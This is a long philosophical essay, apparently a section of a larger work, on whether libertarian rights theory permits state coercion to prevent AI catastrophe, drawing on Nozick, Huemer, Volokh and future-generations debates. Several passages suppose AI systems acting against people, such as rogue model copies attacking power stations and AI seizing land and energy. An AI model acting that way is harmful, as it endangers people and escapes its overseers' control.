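In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks whether side constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", but says he hopes largely to avoid the question. A government that feared an AI catastrophe might have to answer it. Stopping a reckless developer can count as defending people, but the government might also want to tax a farmer who has never used a chatbot, or read the records of a film studio that rents powerful chips. Neither the farmer nor the studio endangers anyone, so the government would be overriding their rights, not defending people against a threat.

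The developer may be as blameless as the farmer. Nozick imagines that you are at the bottom of a well and someone throws an innocent man down it, whose body will crush you. He calls the man an innocent threat, and thinks that a ban on aggression does not rule out using force against him. An engineer who sincerely believes her model is safe may be in the same position, in which case people could stop her without relying on an exception for catastrophes. Nozick finds it harder to say what you may do to innocent shields, such as captives strapped to the front of an enemy tank. If the state cut the power to a data centre to stop a dangerous training run, a hospital that kept its records there would be an innocent shield. The farmer, whose money the state wants, is neither a threat nor a shield.

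### Why an exception is hard for Nozick

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Nozick never explained why rights should prevail over well-being in every case except, perhaps, a catastrophe. His own argument for rights makes the exception awkward. He held that a person can sensibly accept a smaller pain to avoid a larger one, as people do at the dentist, but that nobody can balance one person's loss against another's gain. If a million lives can't outweigh one, it is unclear why eight billion could.

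Nozick also asked what it would mean for a constraint to be overridden. Suppose someone lends you a tool and forbids you to use it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds a set amount. Nozick says the tool is not completely yours, but it is still a tool, even with respect to the restricted use. By analogy, a person whose rights can be overridden only when the gain is very large is still available for other people to use.

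Extinction weakens this objection because the people whose rights the state infringes are also among those it saves. The innocent man whom Nozick's mob wants punished gains nothing from being punished, whereas the farmer would die along with everyone else. If a tax of $20 a year for ten years reduced the farmer's chance of being killed by AI from 1% to 0.5%, he would pay $200 to remove a 0.5% risk of death, which is a good bargain for anyone who values his life at more than $40,000.

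But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if rights protected people only against net losses, they would have no right against interference that leaves them better off. Nozick wanted to forbid such paternalism, yet a government could make the farmer give up smoking on the same grounds. Because the tax benefits the farmer, it doesn't sacrifice him for other people, but he still hasn't agreed to it.

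### Thresholds

Threshold deontology holds that rights bind unless respecting them would allow harm above some very high level. On this view, you may kill an innocent person to save a million others, but not to save five. Many people find both judgments plausible.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), objected that any particular threshold is arbitrary and has odd implications. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and the government can save the people in a flooding mine only by killing an innocent man. If there are 999 people in the mine, it must let them drown. If one more enters, it may kill the man and save them all, so the 999 have a reason to lure somebody in. And if only consequences matter above the threshold, the government may kill 900 innocent people to save 1,000, a net gain of 100 lives, but may not kill one to save 999, a net gain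 of 998.

A threshold deontologist can reply that the threshold is vague, like the boundary of baldness. That answers the complaint that nobody can name the exact number, but it doesn't explain why killing 900 people to save 1,000 would be wrong. A sliding scale handles that case better, because if the state must save 1,000 lives for each person it kills, killing 900 people would be permissible only if it saved 900,000.

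For libertarians, though, a sliding scale has the same drawback as Sobel's proposal, since it would let the state tax people for many purposes that have nothing to do with catastrophe. To prevent this, a libertarian could insist that even a trivial infringement of rights is justified only if it prevents a catastrophe. But then he has to explain why the state may not take $20 from a rich man to save 999 lives.

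Human extinction would exceed any plausible threshold for overriding rights, so the exact threshold hardly matters in that case. But nobody knows whether AI will cause extinction.

### A small chance of passing the threshold

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) describes a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop him only by shooting him. Suppose it would be right to shoot him if he means to kill them and wrong if he is innocent, but you can't be sure which is true. Someone who thinks that killing the innocent is always wrong might permit the shot if the chance that he is innocent is below some limit, say 5%. Now suppose there are two such skiers on separate slopes, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one alone, but the chance that at least one is innocent is nearly 8%, so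 apparently you may not shoot both.

A state that monitored AI companies would face the same difficulty. If it searched 100 companies, each with an independent 4% chance of being harmless, every search would be within a 5% limit. But the chance of searching at least one harmless company would be about 98%, so the programme as a whole would exceed the limit.

Uncertainty about the catastrophe raises a similar problem. Suppose the state may infringe innocent people's rights to prevent a million deaths, and AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people. If the exception requires the catastrophe to be certain or nearly so, it won't cover AI, since hardly anyone is that confident that AI will cause one. But if any chance of a million deaths is enough, the exception will also cover far-fetched disasters like the recipe app's.

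A natural compromise is to multiply the number of deaths by their probability. A 1% chance of extinction is then 80 million expected deaths, eighty times the threshold of one million, and the state could act whenever the chance of extinction was above 1 in 8,000. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will go "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, according to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*. If that meant everyone's death, the expected toll would be at least 800 million. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% implies fewer than 800,000 expected deaths, so he could accept the exception and deny that it applies.

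Multiplying the death toll by its probability also has a strange result. If 900,000 people were certain to die, the state would have to let them die rather than override anyone's rights. But if there were a 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction, the expected toll would be 1.6 million, and the state could override those rights. People who think extinction is especially bad may welcome this, but those who adopted a threshold to keep rights firm in all but the most desperate circumstances probably won't.

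The calculation should also count only the deaths that an infringement would prevent, so the size of the danger does not by itself justify every government response. If reading the film studio's records had a one-in-a-million chance of averting a 1% risk of extinction, it would save 80 expected lives, far short of a million. Officials could get around this limit by combining the search with thousands of others and presenting them as a single programme.

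### The hiker in the cabin

Feinberg described a milder exception in a 1978 essay. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and shelters there for three days, burning the owner's furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought the hiker was justified but owed the owner compensation. The debt suggests the owner's right had not disappeared, since the hiker would owe nothing for burning wood that nobody owned.

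Libertarians can accept this more easily than killing an innocent man, because an owner who receives full compensation ends up no worse off. The libertarian philosopher Loren Lomasky gives the hiker an even stronger claim. He argues that rights exist to let people pursue their own projects, and that somebody who can't otherwise get what he needs to do so has a claim on what others can spare.

Mack's *Non-Absolute Rights and Libertarian Taxation* (2006) explores whether a libertarian who denies that rights are absolute could accept some taxation. The argument would be that a state may take money without consent if it has no other way to prevent a disastrous loss of protection, and if the people it taxes receive something at least as valuable in return. The return would have to be the protection itself, because a state that gave the money back could not pay its police. The same argument might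 apply to a tax that funds asteroid deflection or inspections of AI companies.

But the hiker compensates the cabin's owner in cash, which she can spend as she likes, while the taxpayer receives a service that officials chose. If the taxpayer thinks AI is harmless, she may value the inspections at nothing, and the state can't compensate her in full without returning her money. The tax is therefore harder to justify than the break-in, even though breaking a window looks more like aggression.

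Inspecting the film studio's records is closer to the hiker's case. The state could pay the studio for its time and for any trade secrets that leaked. It would owe the money even if it found nothing, just as the hiker would owe for the window even if the storm cleared as soon as he got inside. Compensation also makes mistakes less serious. If 99 of 100 inspections turned out to be unnecessary, the studios would lose little as long as the state paid them. Money can't repair an unnecessary killing, so the cabin case supports only infringements that compensation can put right.

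### Punishing the rescuers

Some libertarians accept no exceptions. Rothbard applied his principles even to an overcrowded lifeboat. He thought the boat's owner could decide who stayed or, if it had no owner, that the places belonged to whoever reached them first. In his view, a passenger who threw someone with a place overboard to save himself would be a murderer. Rothbard also denied that such extreme cases fairly test a theory of rights, since people rarely face them. That is a reasonable defence of property rules for everyday life, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do if a catastrophe is likely.

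Walter Block, an anarchist economist and an admirer of Rothbard, found this too strict. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a man needs coins for a telephone call that could prevent a nuclear war, but a soldier hesitates to shoot open a Coca-Cola machine because it is private property. Block took the audience's laughter at this scene as a serious objection to the non-aggression principle.

In his own example, Block supposes that tax rates are so high that cutting them would increase the government's revenue. Libertarians would normally support the cut, but here the government would spend the extra money on attacking Mars, and the Martians would respond by destroying the earth. A few libertarians stop the tax cut, which saves everyone but also helps the government take money that taxpayers would otherwise have kept. Block would give them a ticker-tape parade and then punish them to the full extent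 of the law, and he expects that, as good libertarians, they would welcome the punishment.

Block sees libertarianism as a theory about whom to punish, not a rule against ever committing aggression. He applies this view to smaller emergencies too. He holds that someone who drags a suicidal man off a bridge and confines him for a day has acted heroically but has also committed kidnapping and must be punished for it.

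Block argues that the heroes should be punished because they violated the non-aggression principle, but admits that this is not fully convincing if they were right to violate it. The hiker only pays for the damage he did, whereas criminal punishment normally implies that the offender should have acted differently. Block also imagines that the Martians threaten to destroy the earth if anyone punishes the heroes, and concedes that his theory then offers no way to save both the principle and the planet.

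His proposal might still help restrain officials. A minister who expected to go to prison for seizing an innocent company's computers would not do it lightly, but she might also fail to do it when she should. If the chance of catastrophe were 1%, she would face certain punishment for preventing something that would probably never have happened.

### Huemer's case for tyranny

The most troubling argument for an exception comes from Michael Huemer, whom the Cato Institute's *Wide-Ranging Libertarian Philosopher, Reasonable Radical* describes as one of the leading theorists of anarcho-capitalism, the idea that a capitalist society without a state is desirable. In *The Case for Tyranny*, published in July 2020, he wrote that he had until recently known of no very strong argument against libertarianism, but now had one that he found hard to answer. He admitted that his title was partly a joke.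 He thought the argument supported "a pretty intrusive state", though he was not defending concentration camps, censorship or the abolition of private property.

He begins with the value of the future. If humanity lasts another million years with a population of 8 billion and an average life of 80 years, 100 trillion people will live in the future. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century therefore means an expected loss of 100 million lives, although most people would laugh at anyone who worried about such a small risk.

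Huemer then argues that crime has always been the one drawback of freedom. In his view, the Soviet bloc had very little crime because the state spied on everyone, but poverty and oppression vastly outweighed this advantage. Free societies could tolerate their criminals because one person could do only limited damage. A terrorist might kill hundreds of people, or in one case thousands, but killing more required a government.

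Huemer expects technology to change this. More advanced technologies tend to have larger effects and to require less money, time and skill, and people can use nearly all of them for evil. A jet can carry passengers across an ocean because it holds a great deal of energy, which is also why terrorists can use it to destroy a building. An AI system that can work out how to save lives can also work out how to kill people. If these trends continue for long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. Huemer imagines a household device for genetic engineering that could produce an adorable, long-lived kitten, or a virus that spreads like Covid-19 and is as deadly as AIDS.

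He thinks humanity would not survive long after that. This assumes only that people vary enough that, among 8 billion, at least one will think destroying the world is a good idea.

Huemer considers three responses. The first is for governments to restrict only the most dangerous technologies, as they have done with nuclear weapons, but this may fail once there are many such technologies and nobody can foresee every way of misusing them. The second is to build defences, but people may not foresee every threat, and it is usually cheaper to destroy things than to protect them. He recalls that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the Soviets that if they built a missile defence system, the United States would build more missiles. The third is to monitor everyone all the time, including officials, so that others can step in as soon as someone tries to destroy the world. Huemer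 also lists "a better alternative" as a fourth option, which he leaves blank and asks readers to fill in.

### His answers to readers

Several readers objected that states are the greatest danger. Huemer agreed that governments create existential risks, but denied that they create more than individuals would. He was nearly certain that humanity would be gone within a year if every individual could destroy it. He thought it would last many times longer if only the largest governments could, because a large group is much less likely to choose extinction than its craziest member is.

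Others suggested better moral education, or genetic changes that would make people less destructive. Huemer answered that some people kill themselves or choose celibacy even though humans evolved to survive and reproduce, and some commit murder even though their culture teaches them not to. Evolution and culture make such behaviour rare, but not rare enough if 8 billion people can each end the world. When a reader proposed monitoring dangerous machines rather than people, Huemer replied that people would disable the software. He also doubted that space colonies would come in time to save humanity, which is much closer to being able to destroy a planet than to settling another one.

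Huemer did not answer every objection. One reader recalled that his book defends anarchism partly by arguing that defence takes fewer resources than attack, whereas the essay assumes the opposite. The two claims may be compatible, because conquering a country and holding it is much harder than destroying it, but the essay doesn't explain this. The same reader argued that a world-ending technology would probably cause smaller disasters first, so people would have some warning before they had to give up their freedom.

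The best objection uses Huemer's own numbers. A reader pointed out that if tyranny halved the quality of life, it would be as bad as losing 50 trillion future lives. Even a 1% loss of quality over the whole million years would equal the loss of a trillion lives, which is 10,000 times the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk. Permanent monitoring that did this much damage would be worth having only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one percentage point. It easily meets that threshold if Huemer is right that extinction would otherwise follow within a year, but falls far short of it for the tiny risks he opens the essay with.

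Huemer doesn't seem to have found an answer that satisfies him. He discussed the essay in a 2021 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Michael Huemer*. The interviewer asked about Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, roughly the idea that some future technology will probably devastate civilisation unless governments become much better at policing and cooperation. According to a comment on the online discussion *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer called it "the strongest argument for a strong state". He was interested in the novelist Neal Stephenson's idea of "distributed monitoring", but was not ready to advocate it. He was still an anarchist in July 2025, when he argued in *The Right Anarchy* that anarchists should be capitalists.

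Huemer appears to be less worried about AI than his essay might suggest. *Michael Huemer Is Wrong About AI Hype*, a reply by an admirer, reports that he wrote an article concluding that AI is over-hyped. The admirer objects that AI would probably upend the world even if it took 40 years to arrive. Huemer could accept that and still think current systems are over-hyped, since his essay is about where technology leads in the long run and its main example is a virus.

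### Can the exception stay narrow?

The hiker's case has limits. He can see the storm, has no other shelter, takes only what he needs, leaves when the weather clears, and pays for what he took. An exception with the same limits would let a state do very little to innocent people. The state might inspect the film studio's records at its own expense if it had good evidence of a serious danger and no other way to find out who was training a dangerous model.

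Monitoring everyone forever would break nearly all of these limits. Nobody can uninvent the technology, so unlike the storm in Huemer's essay, the danger would never pass, and the state would never have a reason to stop. Governments often keep emergency powers even after ordinary emergencies end. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on Bostrom's idea, argues that the downsides of global surveillance probably outweigh its benefits, and warns against relying on a system with a single point of failure. Bostrom's own claim is also weaker than it sounds. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* explains that he thinks a vulnerable world would give people a considerable reason to want such surveillance, not that they should want it all things considered.

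One of Huemer's readers proposed a state that controls dangerous technologies strictly but otherwise leaves people alone. Huemer didn't reply, but he had already argued that targeted restrictions fail when nobody knows which technologies to restrict. That argument is weaker for frontier AI today, because governments know which technology they are worried about, and only a few companies can afford the data centres needed to train the most capable models. A state could watch those companies without watching everyone else, and it could usually justify this as defence, without needing to claim that catastrophes are an exception to rights.

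This could change if computing became cheap enough for someone to train an equally dangerous model at home. The state could then find the model only by searching the homes of people who were almost all harmless. A libertarian who had accepted the exception for the film studio would have to say whether it also covered those homes, since the threat would be just as large.

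## Do future generations have rights against extinction?

Huemer's figure of 100 trillion future people makes even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction look terrible. Most arguments that extinction is far worse than other disasters also depend on people who do not exist yet. Libertarian rights, however, belong to individuals. If an AI system killed everyone alive today, those 100 trillion people would never exist, and it is unclear how the system's developer could violate their rights.

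Whether future generations have rights against extinction affects how much force a libertarian could justify. In *Duties to, and Rights of, Future Generations*, the libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson treats any proposal to compel people, or to take their money without consent, as a claim about rights. He warns that if future people have rights against those alive now, politicians will probably cite those rights to defend taxes and all sorts of restrictions on how people live.

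### Who can have a right?

Philosophers disagree about what rights are for. On the choice theory, or will theory, a right protects its holder's choices, so only someone who can enforce or waive a right can have it. For example, the owner of a bicycle can let you ride it or forbid you to, and her right consists in that control. On the interest theory, a right protects its holder's interests, whether or not she can make such decisions. A baby can have a right not to be burned because being burned would hurt her.

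People living in 2200 cannot enforce a duty against a developer working in 2026, or release the developer from it. Hillel Steiner and other choice theorists therefore conclude that such distant people have no rights against anyone alive today, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains.

This is a serious obstacle because libertarians have traditionally accepted the choice theory. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, knew of no libertarian who had adopted the interest theory. Libertarians have avoided it mainly because it could let others use force on a competent adult for his own good, for example to stop him from smoking. But the choice theory is awkward too, because its supporters usually take it to mean that young children, who can't yet make considered choices, have no rights either.

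Steiner and Vallentyne describe a case that challenges choice theory. You set a time bomb today that is certain to kill a particular adult who will come into existence tomorrow. She has no rights when you set it, but she will have a right to life when it explodes. They think you arguably wrong her, though they leave the question open. A choice theorist could reply that you will still be alive tomorrow and will then owe it to her to disarm the bomb. That reply fails if the fuse takes 150 years, because you will have died before any victim is born. It would be strange if a bomber could avoid wronging anyone by choosing a long enough fuse.

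Some philosophers argue that future people can't have rights because they don't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that an act today can violate a right that somebody will have later. This seems correct, and it explains what is wrong with the long fuse.

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, defended a version of the interest theory that covers future people. He argued that a being can have rights if it has interests or will come to have them. Nobody knows who will be alive in five centuries, but those people will need living space, fertile soil and fresh air, and people today can damage all of these. Feinberg compared them to shadowy figures in the distance. Someone who can tell that the figures are human has a duty not to throw bombs towards them, even without knowing who they are or how many.

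Vallentyne has suggested a compromise that might suit libertarians better. Under his theory, rights protect both choices and interests, but choices always take priority. A competent adult may smoke because he validly consents to it. When somebody has neither consented nor objected, her interests decide whether an act violates her rights. Babies and future people can't make the relevant choices, so only their interests count. A developer whose system was going to kill people in 2200 would therefore be violating their rights, but others would still not be permitted to stop the adult from smoking.

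### Who will exist?

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a different difficulty. Who is born depends on which sperm fertilises which egg, so any policy that affects when or with whom people have children also changes who will exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births. Most of those children would probably not exist if neither parent had taken part. A five-year delay to frontier AI would also change where people worked and whom they met, so different people would probably be alive in 2200.

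Suppose a government lets AI companies race ahead, and as a result the people of 2200 are poor but still glad to be alive. They can't complain that slowing AI development would have made them better off, because other people would then have been born instead. If harming someone means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been, the government has not harmed any of them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

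One response is to adopt a threshold view of harm, on which you harm someone if you cause her to live below some minimum standard, such as being able to meet her basic needs, even if she would not otherwise have existed. Libertarians are unlikely to accept a general right to have one's needs met, but they can make a similar argument about freedom. A woman born into slavery might never have existed if her parents had not been enslaved on the same plantation. Her owner still violates her rights, and he cannot defend himself by saying that she should be grateful for being born.

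The same answer would apply if AI systems held the people of 2200 in permanent subjection. Those people could object without showing that they would have been better off never existing. If future people can have rights at all, the non-identity problem does not prevent a libertarian from condemning a developer who knowingly caused their subjection.

### The people who are never born

Extinction presents a further problem because if an AI system killed everyone in 2030, nobody would be alive in 2200 to be poor or enslaved, or to have a complaint.

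Feinberg believed that future people have rights, but that these rights depend on their coming into existence, which they have no right to do. He imagined everyone on earth converting to a religion that demands sexual abstinence, so that the species dies out within a few decades. He thought this would be "deplorable, lamentable, and a deeply moving tragedy", but would violate nobody's rights. Steiner and Vallentyne agree that no one owes a possible person a duty to create her, however wonderful her life would be. If people did owe such duties, a couple who decided against a third child would be wronging the child they never had.

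Feinberg's example suggests that if a developer killed everyone, the generations who would have followed would not be additional victims. It doesn't excuse the killing itself, because his converts die out by choice.

Whether an extinction violates future people's rights depends on when it happens. If an AI system released today killed everyone in 2200, all of its victims would be people who are not yet born. They would exist when it struck, so on the interest theory, killing them would violate their right to life. If the same system struck in 2030, those people would never exist. So a future person can have a right against being killed in an extinction, but not against an extinction that prevents her from being born. Even on the theory most favourable to future generations, an extinction violates the right to life only of the people alive when it happens, who would number far fewer than 100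 trillion.

### Leaving enough for later generations

Another argument for protecting future people starts from property. John Locke held that people may take unowned resources for themselves as long as they leave "enough and as good" for others. This condition, the Lockean proviso, might require each generation to leave something for the next.

Steiner and Vallentyne are left-libertarians, who combine self-ownership with the view that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. They would apply the proviso to using resources as well as claiming them, since someone could devastate forests and rivers without claiming to own them. On their version, nobody may disadvantage others by using or claiming resources in a way that leaves them a less valuable opportunity to use resources. Suppose the world contains 90 units of resources, and ten people live in it before another twenty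 are born. Each of the thirty is entitled to an equal share, so each of the first ten may use up only three units, unless they leave something else of equal value.

But if the twenty were never going to be born, the first ten could use up nine units each. The proviso governs how people divide resources with those who follow them, but it doesn't require them to ensure that anyone follows. Extinction therefore doesn't violate the proviso, and a generation that knew it was the last could permissibly consume more.

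Some disasters that people would survive do violate the proviso. If AI systems seized most of the world's land and energy, later generations could complain that they had not received their share. But a developer might also appeal to the proviso. Steiner and Vallentyne let people make up for the resources they use by leaving behind knowledge and technology, and they speculate that, on average, future people will have opportunities at least as good as people have today. A developer could claim that advanced AI is the most valuable inheritance anyone has ever left. That inheritance might compensate later generations for the oil or copper used up, but it couldn't justify killing them, because killing violates self-ownership no matter how much the victim inherited.

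Many right-libertarians, including Rothbard and Narveson, reject the proviso altogether. Steiner and Vallentyne object that, if there is no proviso, a person could destroy the whole world without injustice as long as no one else had claimed any of it.

### Children who are already alive

Gheaus (2016), in *The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations*, tries to derive a duty to preserve humanity's future solely from the rights of children alive today. This avoids both the non-identity problem and the problem that future people may never be born. She argues that every child has a right to adequate prospects in life. For children who could become adequate parents, this includes having enough resources to raise children of their own justly. They can't do that unless their children will also have enough to raise children, and the same reasoning applies to every later generation.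 Adults therefore owe today's children a world that can support human life indefinitely, even if they owe nothing directly to people not yet born.

Her argument is ingenious, but it relies on the interest theory of rights, and she acknowledges that most libertarians prefer the choice theory. It also requires people to preserve resources for other people's children, a positive duty that most right-libertarians would reject.

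Libertarians can reach part of Gheaus's conclusion more easily. If an AI system designed a virus that painlessly sterilised everyone, nobody would die early, but today's children would be the last generation. Gheaus could say that the virus had taken away their chance to be parents. A libertarian could say that it had invaded everyone's bodies without consent. This objection doesn't depend on the people who will never be born. But if everyone freely chose not to have children, the libertarian would have no grounds for stopping them.

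A strict choice theorist would have trouble counting babies among the victims of the virus, or of an ordinary massacre. That is a good reason to prefer something like Vallentyne's compromise. But the case against a dangerous AI project does not depend on that compromise, since the project also endangers billions of adults.

### What the living want for the future

Many people care about what happens after their deaths. A botanist might plant an oak wood that will take two centuries to mature, and extinction would make her work pointless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposed duty not to wilfully destroy the conditions such projects need. People would owe this duty to their contemporaries and to the dead who left them valuable things, not to the unborn. Gheaus mentions the philosopher Joseph Mazor's related view that adults owe one another duties concerning future generations.

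Libertarians will want to know whether anyone may enforce these duties. Vallentyne and Mazor define justice as concerned with duties that people may use force or threats to make others fulfil. Other duties may be important, but they don't justify coercion. If the botanist owns her wood, she has a right that nobody burn it down. It is much harder to show that she has a right to descendants who will enjoy it, since that would apparently entitle her to make other people have children.

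Narveson thinks people should help future generations if they like the idea of those generations flourishing, expect them to exist and can do something for them. He expects that nearly all his readers care about the future, as he does, but he would leave alone anyone who doesn't. On this view, someone who wants humanity to last could donate to AI safety research but could not make an indifferent neighbour pay for it.

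Even so, Narveson's view does little to excuse a reckless developer. He says that if he knew a child of his would murder someone, he would owe it to the victim not to have that child. A developer who knew that its system would kill people would presumably owe it to them not to build it. Narveson doesn't extend this duty to every small risk. He would allow 500 births even if one of the children would become a murderer, because he thinks nobody should prevent murders by preventing a whole society from existing. Cancelling a training run would not prevent a society from existing, so this reason does not apply to it.

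### Does the libertarian case need future generations?

If a project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each living person has a serious complaint against it, so a libertarian can object without appealing to the rights of future generations. Some cost-benefit estimates of AI risk also count only living people.

Future generations would matter more to the argument if the risk were tiny, because people alive today would have weaker complaints, while the expected loss of future lives would still be enormous by Huemer's count. A libertarian can't treat those lost lives as rights violations. He could count them only under an exception for catastrophes, which would mean overriding the developer's rights for the sake of a better future.

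If only the rights of living people count, a disaster that kills all 8 billion people is little more than 1% worse than one that kills 7.9 billion and leaves 100 million to rebuild. Many people would say that extinction is vastly worse, because it also ends human history. A libertarian may agree, but can't use that difference to justify force without appealing to something other than rights.

A libertarian making this argument needs future people to have rights if the danger is delayed. A system that did nothing for 150 years and then killed everyone would threaten nobody alive today, so only its future victims could have a complaint. But most of the worrying forecasts about AI concern this century, and many of today's children can expect to live through most of it.

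## Is protection from AI catastrophe a job for the minimal state?

The fourth step of the five-step argument is that the state is the proper agent to use force against a dangerous developer. Most libertarians who accept any state accept only a minimal, or night-watchman, state. It may run police, courts and an army, but it may not run hospitals or pay pensions, because the rights of a sick or elderly person who lacks money have not necessarily been violated.

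Supporters of a minimal state rarely dispute that it should defend the country, and they have two separate reasons. An invading army kills people and seizes their property, so an army that repels it protects rights. Defence is also a public good, so people are tempted to let their neighbours pay for it. Both reasons apply to invasions, but one can apply without the other. A bodyguard protects rights, but he can ignore anyone who hasn't hired him, so his service is not a public good. Stopping an asteroid would be a public good, but it is not clear that it would protect anybody's rights.

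### The asteroid debate

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Asteroid defense and libertarianism* (2011), the American law professor Sasha Volokh agreed that the US Constitution lets Congress spend tax money on protecting the earth from an asteroid, but thought that the tax might still be morally illegitimate. In his view, a government may violate people's rights by taxing them if doing so protects rights to a greater extent, as it does when the tax funds police, courts and the military. But an asteroid, like lightning or a falling tree, doesn't obviously violate anyone's rights, so he was not sure he could justify a tax to stop one.

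Suppose a government takes $30 from each of 300 million people to pay for a mission to stop an asteroid that would otherwise kill everyone. By Volokh's count, the tax violates 300 million people's rights and prevents no rights violations. The economist Bryan Caplan once raised the asteroid case with Volokh to show that his view led to absurdity. Volokh answered that this argument doesn't work against "someone who's willing to be absurd", but he admitted that the conclusion made him uncomfortable and said he was open to persuasion.

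He did allow one exception. If news of the asteroid would cause widespread looting, the government could tax people to prevent the looting. This would not apply if the public didn't know about the asteroid, so a government that kept it secret would lose its justification for saving everyone.

The economist Brad DeLong called Volokh's post proof that America's libertarians were completely insane. John Q (2011), in *The Onion meets Poe's Law*, predicted that libertarians would soon deny that asteroids exist. But one of his readers pointed out why Volokh might have reason to keep his position. If the state may tax people to stop an asteroid because everyone is better off, the same argument can be made about disease, contaminated food or poverty. Volokh keeps his state small by distinguishing violations of rights from natural misfortunes.

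Ilya Somin, another libertarian law professor, replied to Volokh and then complained that DeLong had misrepresented his position, in two posts listed by TaxProf Blog. Those who want the state to deflect asteroids usually argue that this is a public good. An article from the Hoover Institution argues that anyone who thinks governments should provide true public goods should want them to provide asteroid defence, and that the US government is almost certainly spending too little on it. The libertarian magazine Reason likewise compares asteroid defence to national defence. *A Note on the Libertarian Asteroid Dilemma* (2011), by a critic of libertarianism at Social Democracy for the 21st Century, points out that this reasoning is a problem only for libertarians who start from natural rights, since those who defend a limited state on utilitarian grounds can accept it.

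The economist Robert Murphy criticised Volokh from the opposite direction in the Mises Institute's *Empirical Evidence That Brad DeLong Is Completely Obtuse*. He agreed that nobody may steal to prevent deaths from natural causes, just as nobody may kill a man and use his organs to save three others. But he also denied that the state may steal to prevent other people from stealing, so he rejected taxes even for police. Volokh's willingness to violate some rights in order to protect more is also close to the "utilitarianism of rights" that Nozick rejected. Anyone who accepts side constraints therefore needs another justification for taxing an innocent farmer, whether the money pays for courts or rockets.

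### Could volunteers save the world?

Murphy thought people could stop an asteroid without taxes. An organisation would collect pledges of $100 each, payable to whichever company averted the danger. A named list of astronomers and physicists would decide by a 95% vote whether a company had succeeded. The organisation would publish the pledgers' names, so that others could shame rich people who refused. If 100 million people signed, the prize would be $10 billion, and investors would fund the companies they thought most likely to win it.

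The Mises Institute's *Keep Your Laws Off My Asteroid!* adds that government involvement could make things worse, because scientists would stop looking for the best way to prevent a collision and work on whatever approach officials chose to fund. If that approach failed, there might be no alternative ready.

The private B612 Foundation has an institute that develops software for finding and tracking asteroids. But commercial insurance seems hopeless. When someone on a mailing list suggested that insurers would want to avoid paying out for an asteroid, Sullivan (2011), in *libertarian (asteroid) defense*, asked who would make or receive payments after the end of the world. Insurers do best with small, frequent disasters that don't strike all their customers at once.

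Murphy's pledges avoid that difficulty, because the company collects its money only if the world survives. But they would suit AI poorly, because experts disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all, and no observation would convince 95% of them that the danger had passed. Astronomers, by contrast, can measure an asteroid's path and agree that it will now miss. A prize could reward a specific advance in AI safety, but nobody would have to use that advance.

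Donors could instead pay developers to stop. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, values Anthropic at $800 billion, so a $10 billion prize would be little more than 1% of that one company's value. Paying would also invite something like Nozick's protection racket, in which companies started dangerous projects just to be paid to abandon them.

### Whose rights would a catastrophe violate?

Nobody creates the asteroid in Volokh's case, so the only question is whether the state may tax people to stop it. Marks (2022), in *The Worst Case*, cites a warning from the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro that any method of deflecting a large asteroid could also do great damage to the earth, for example by steering one towards it. Suppose a mining company tows an asteroid into orbit to extract its metals, with a 1% chance of dropping it on the earth. The impact would do the same damage as that of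 a natural asteroid, but the company would be exposing everyone to a risk of death without their consent. A minimal state could stop the company for the same reason that it could stop someone from playing Russian roulette on other people.

The table applies Volokh's distinction to five kinds of disaster. The last column is about taxes, and anyone who shares Murphy's view would answer "no" there in every row.

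| Threat | Would it violate people's rights? | Who would violate them? | May the state tax people to prevent it, on Volokh's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disaster, such as an asteroid | No | Nobody | No, unless it would lead to enough looting or other crime |
| Foreign attack using AI | Yes | Those who order the attack and carry it out | Yes |
| Criminal misuse of AI | Yes | The criminal, and anyone who knowingly helps | Yes |
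| Negligent development | Yes, if the risk is serious | The developer | Yes |
| An AI system acting on its own | Disputed | The developer, the system or nobody | It depends on the answer to the previous question |

The last row is hard because the answer depends on whether an AI system is a mechanism or an agent, as it does with Nozick's rule about later decisions to do wrong. A mechanism's failure is a case of negligence or accident. A moral agent, able to understand rights and choose whether to respect them, can violate rights itself, so the state may resist it as it would resist a murderer.

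A system might also be something in between, able to plan well but unable to have duties. A bear that kills a hiker does not violate her rights, because bears have no duties, and on Volokh's view the state apparently could not tax people to keep bears away from footpaths. But if a man releases a bear in a town, the residents can blame him for what it does. An AI system is more like the released bear, because it has makers.

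This answer is less satisfying when the makers have disappeared. Imagine a company that trains a model with every precaution known at the time and then goes bankrupt. Years later, copies of the model on the internet begin attacking power stations. Nobody is left to restrain or sue. If the company had imposed a serious risk, the attack would complete a violation that the company began, as when a bomb explodes after the bomber has died. But if the risk had seemed no greater than one in a trillion, and the model has no duties, the deaths would count as natural, and Volokh could not justify a tax to prevent them.

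That is hard to believe, because the victims would die in either case and the state could save them by the same means. Another of John Q's readers made a similar point as a joke, proposing that scientists declare that asteroids contain spirits who hate freedom and that cancer cells are deviants who have broken the social contract, so that Volokh could let the government fight both. The new labels would not change the danger. With AI, however, philosophers sincerely disagree about which label is correct, so a government that followed Volokh would have to settle a dispute about the nature of minds before it could fund a defence against rogue machines.

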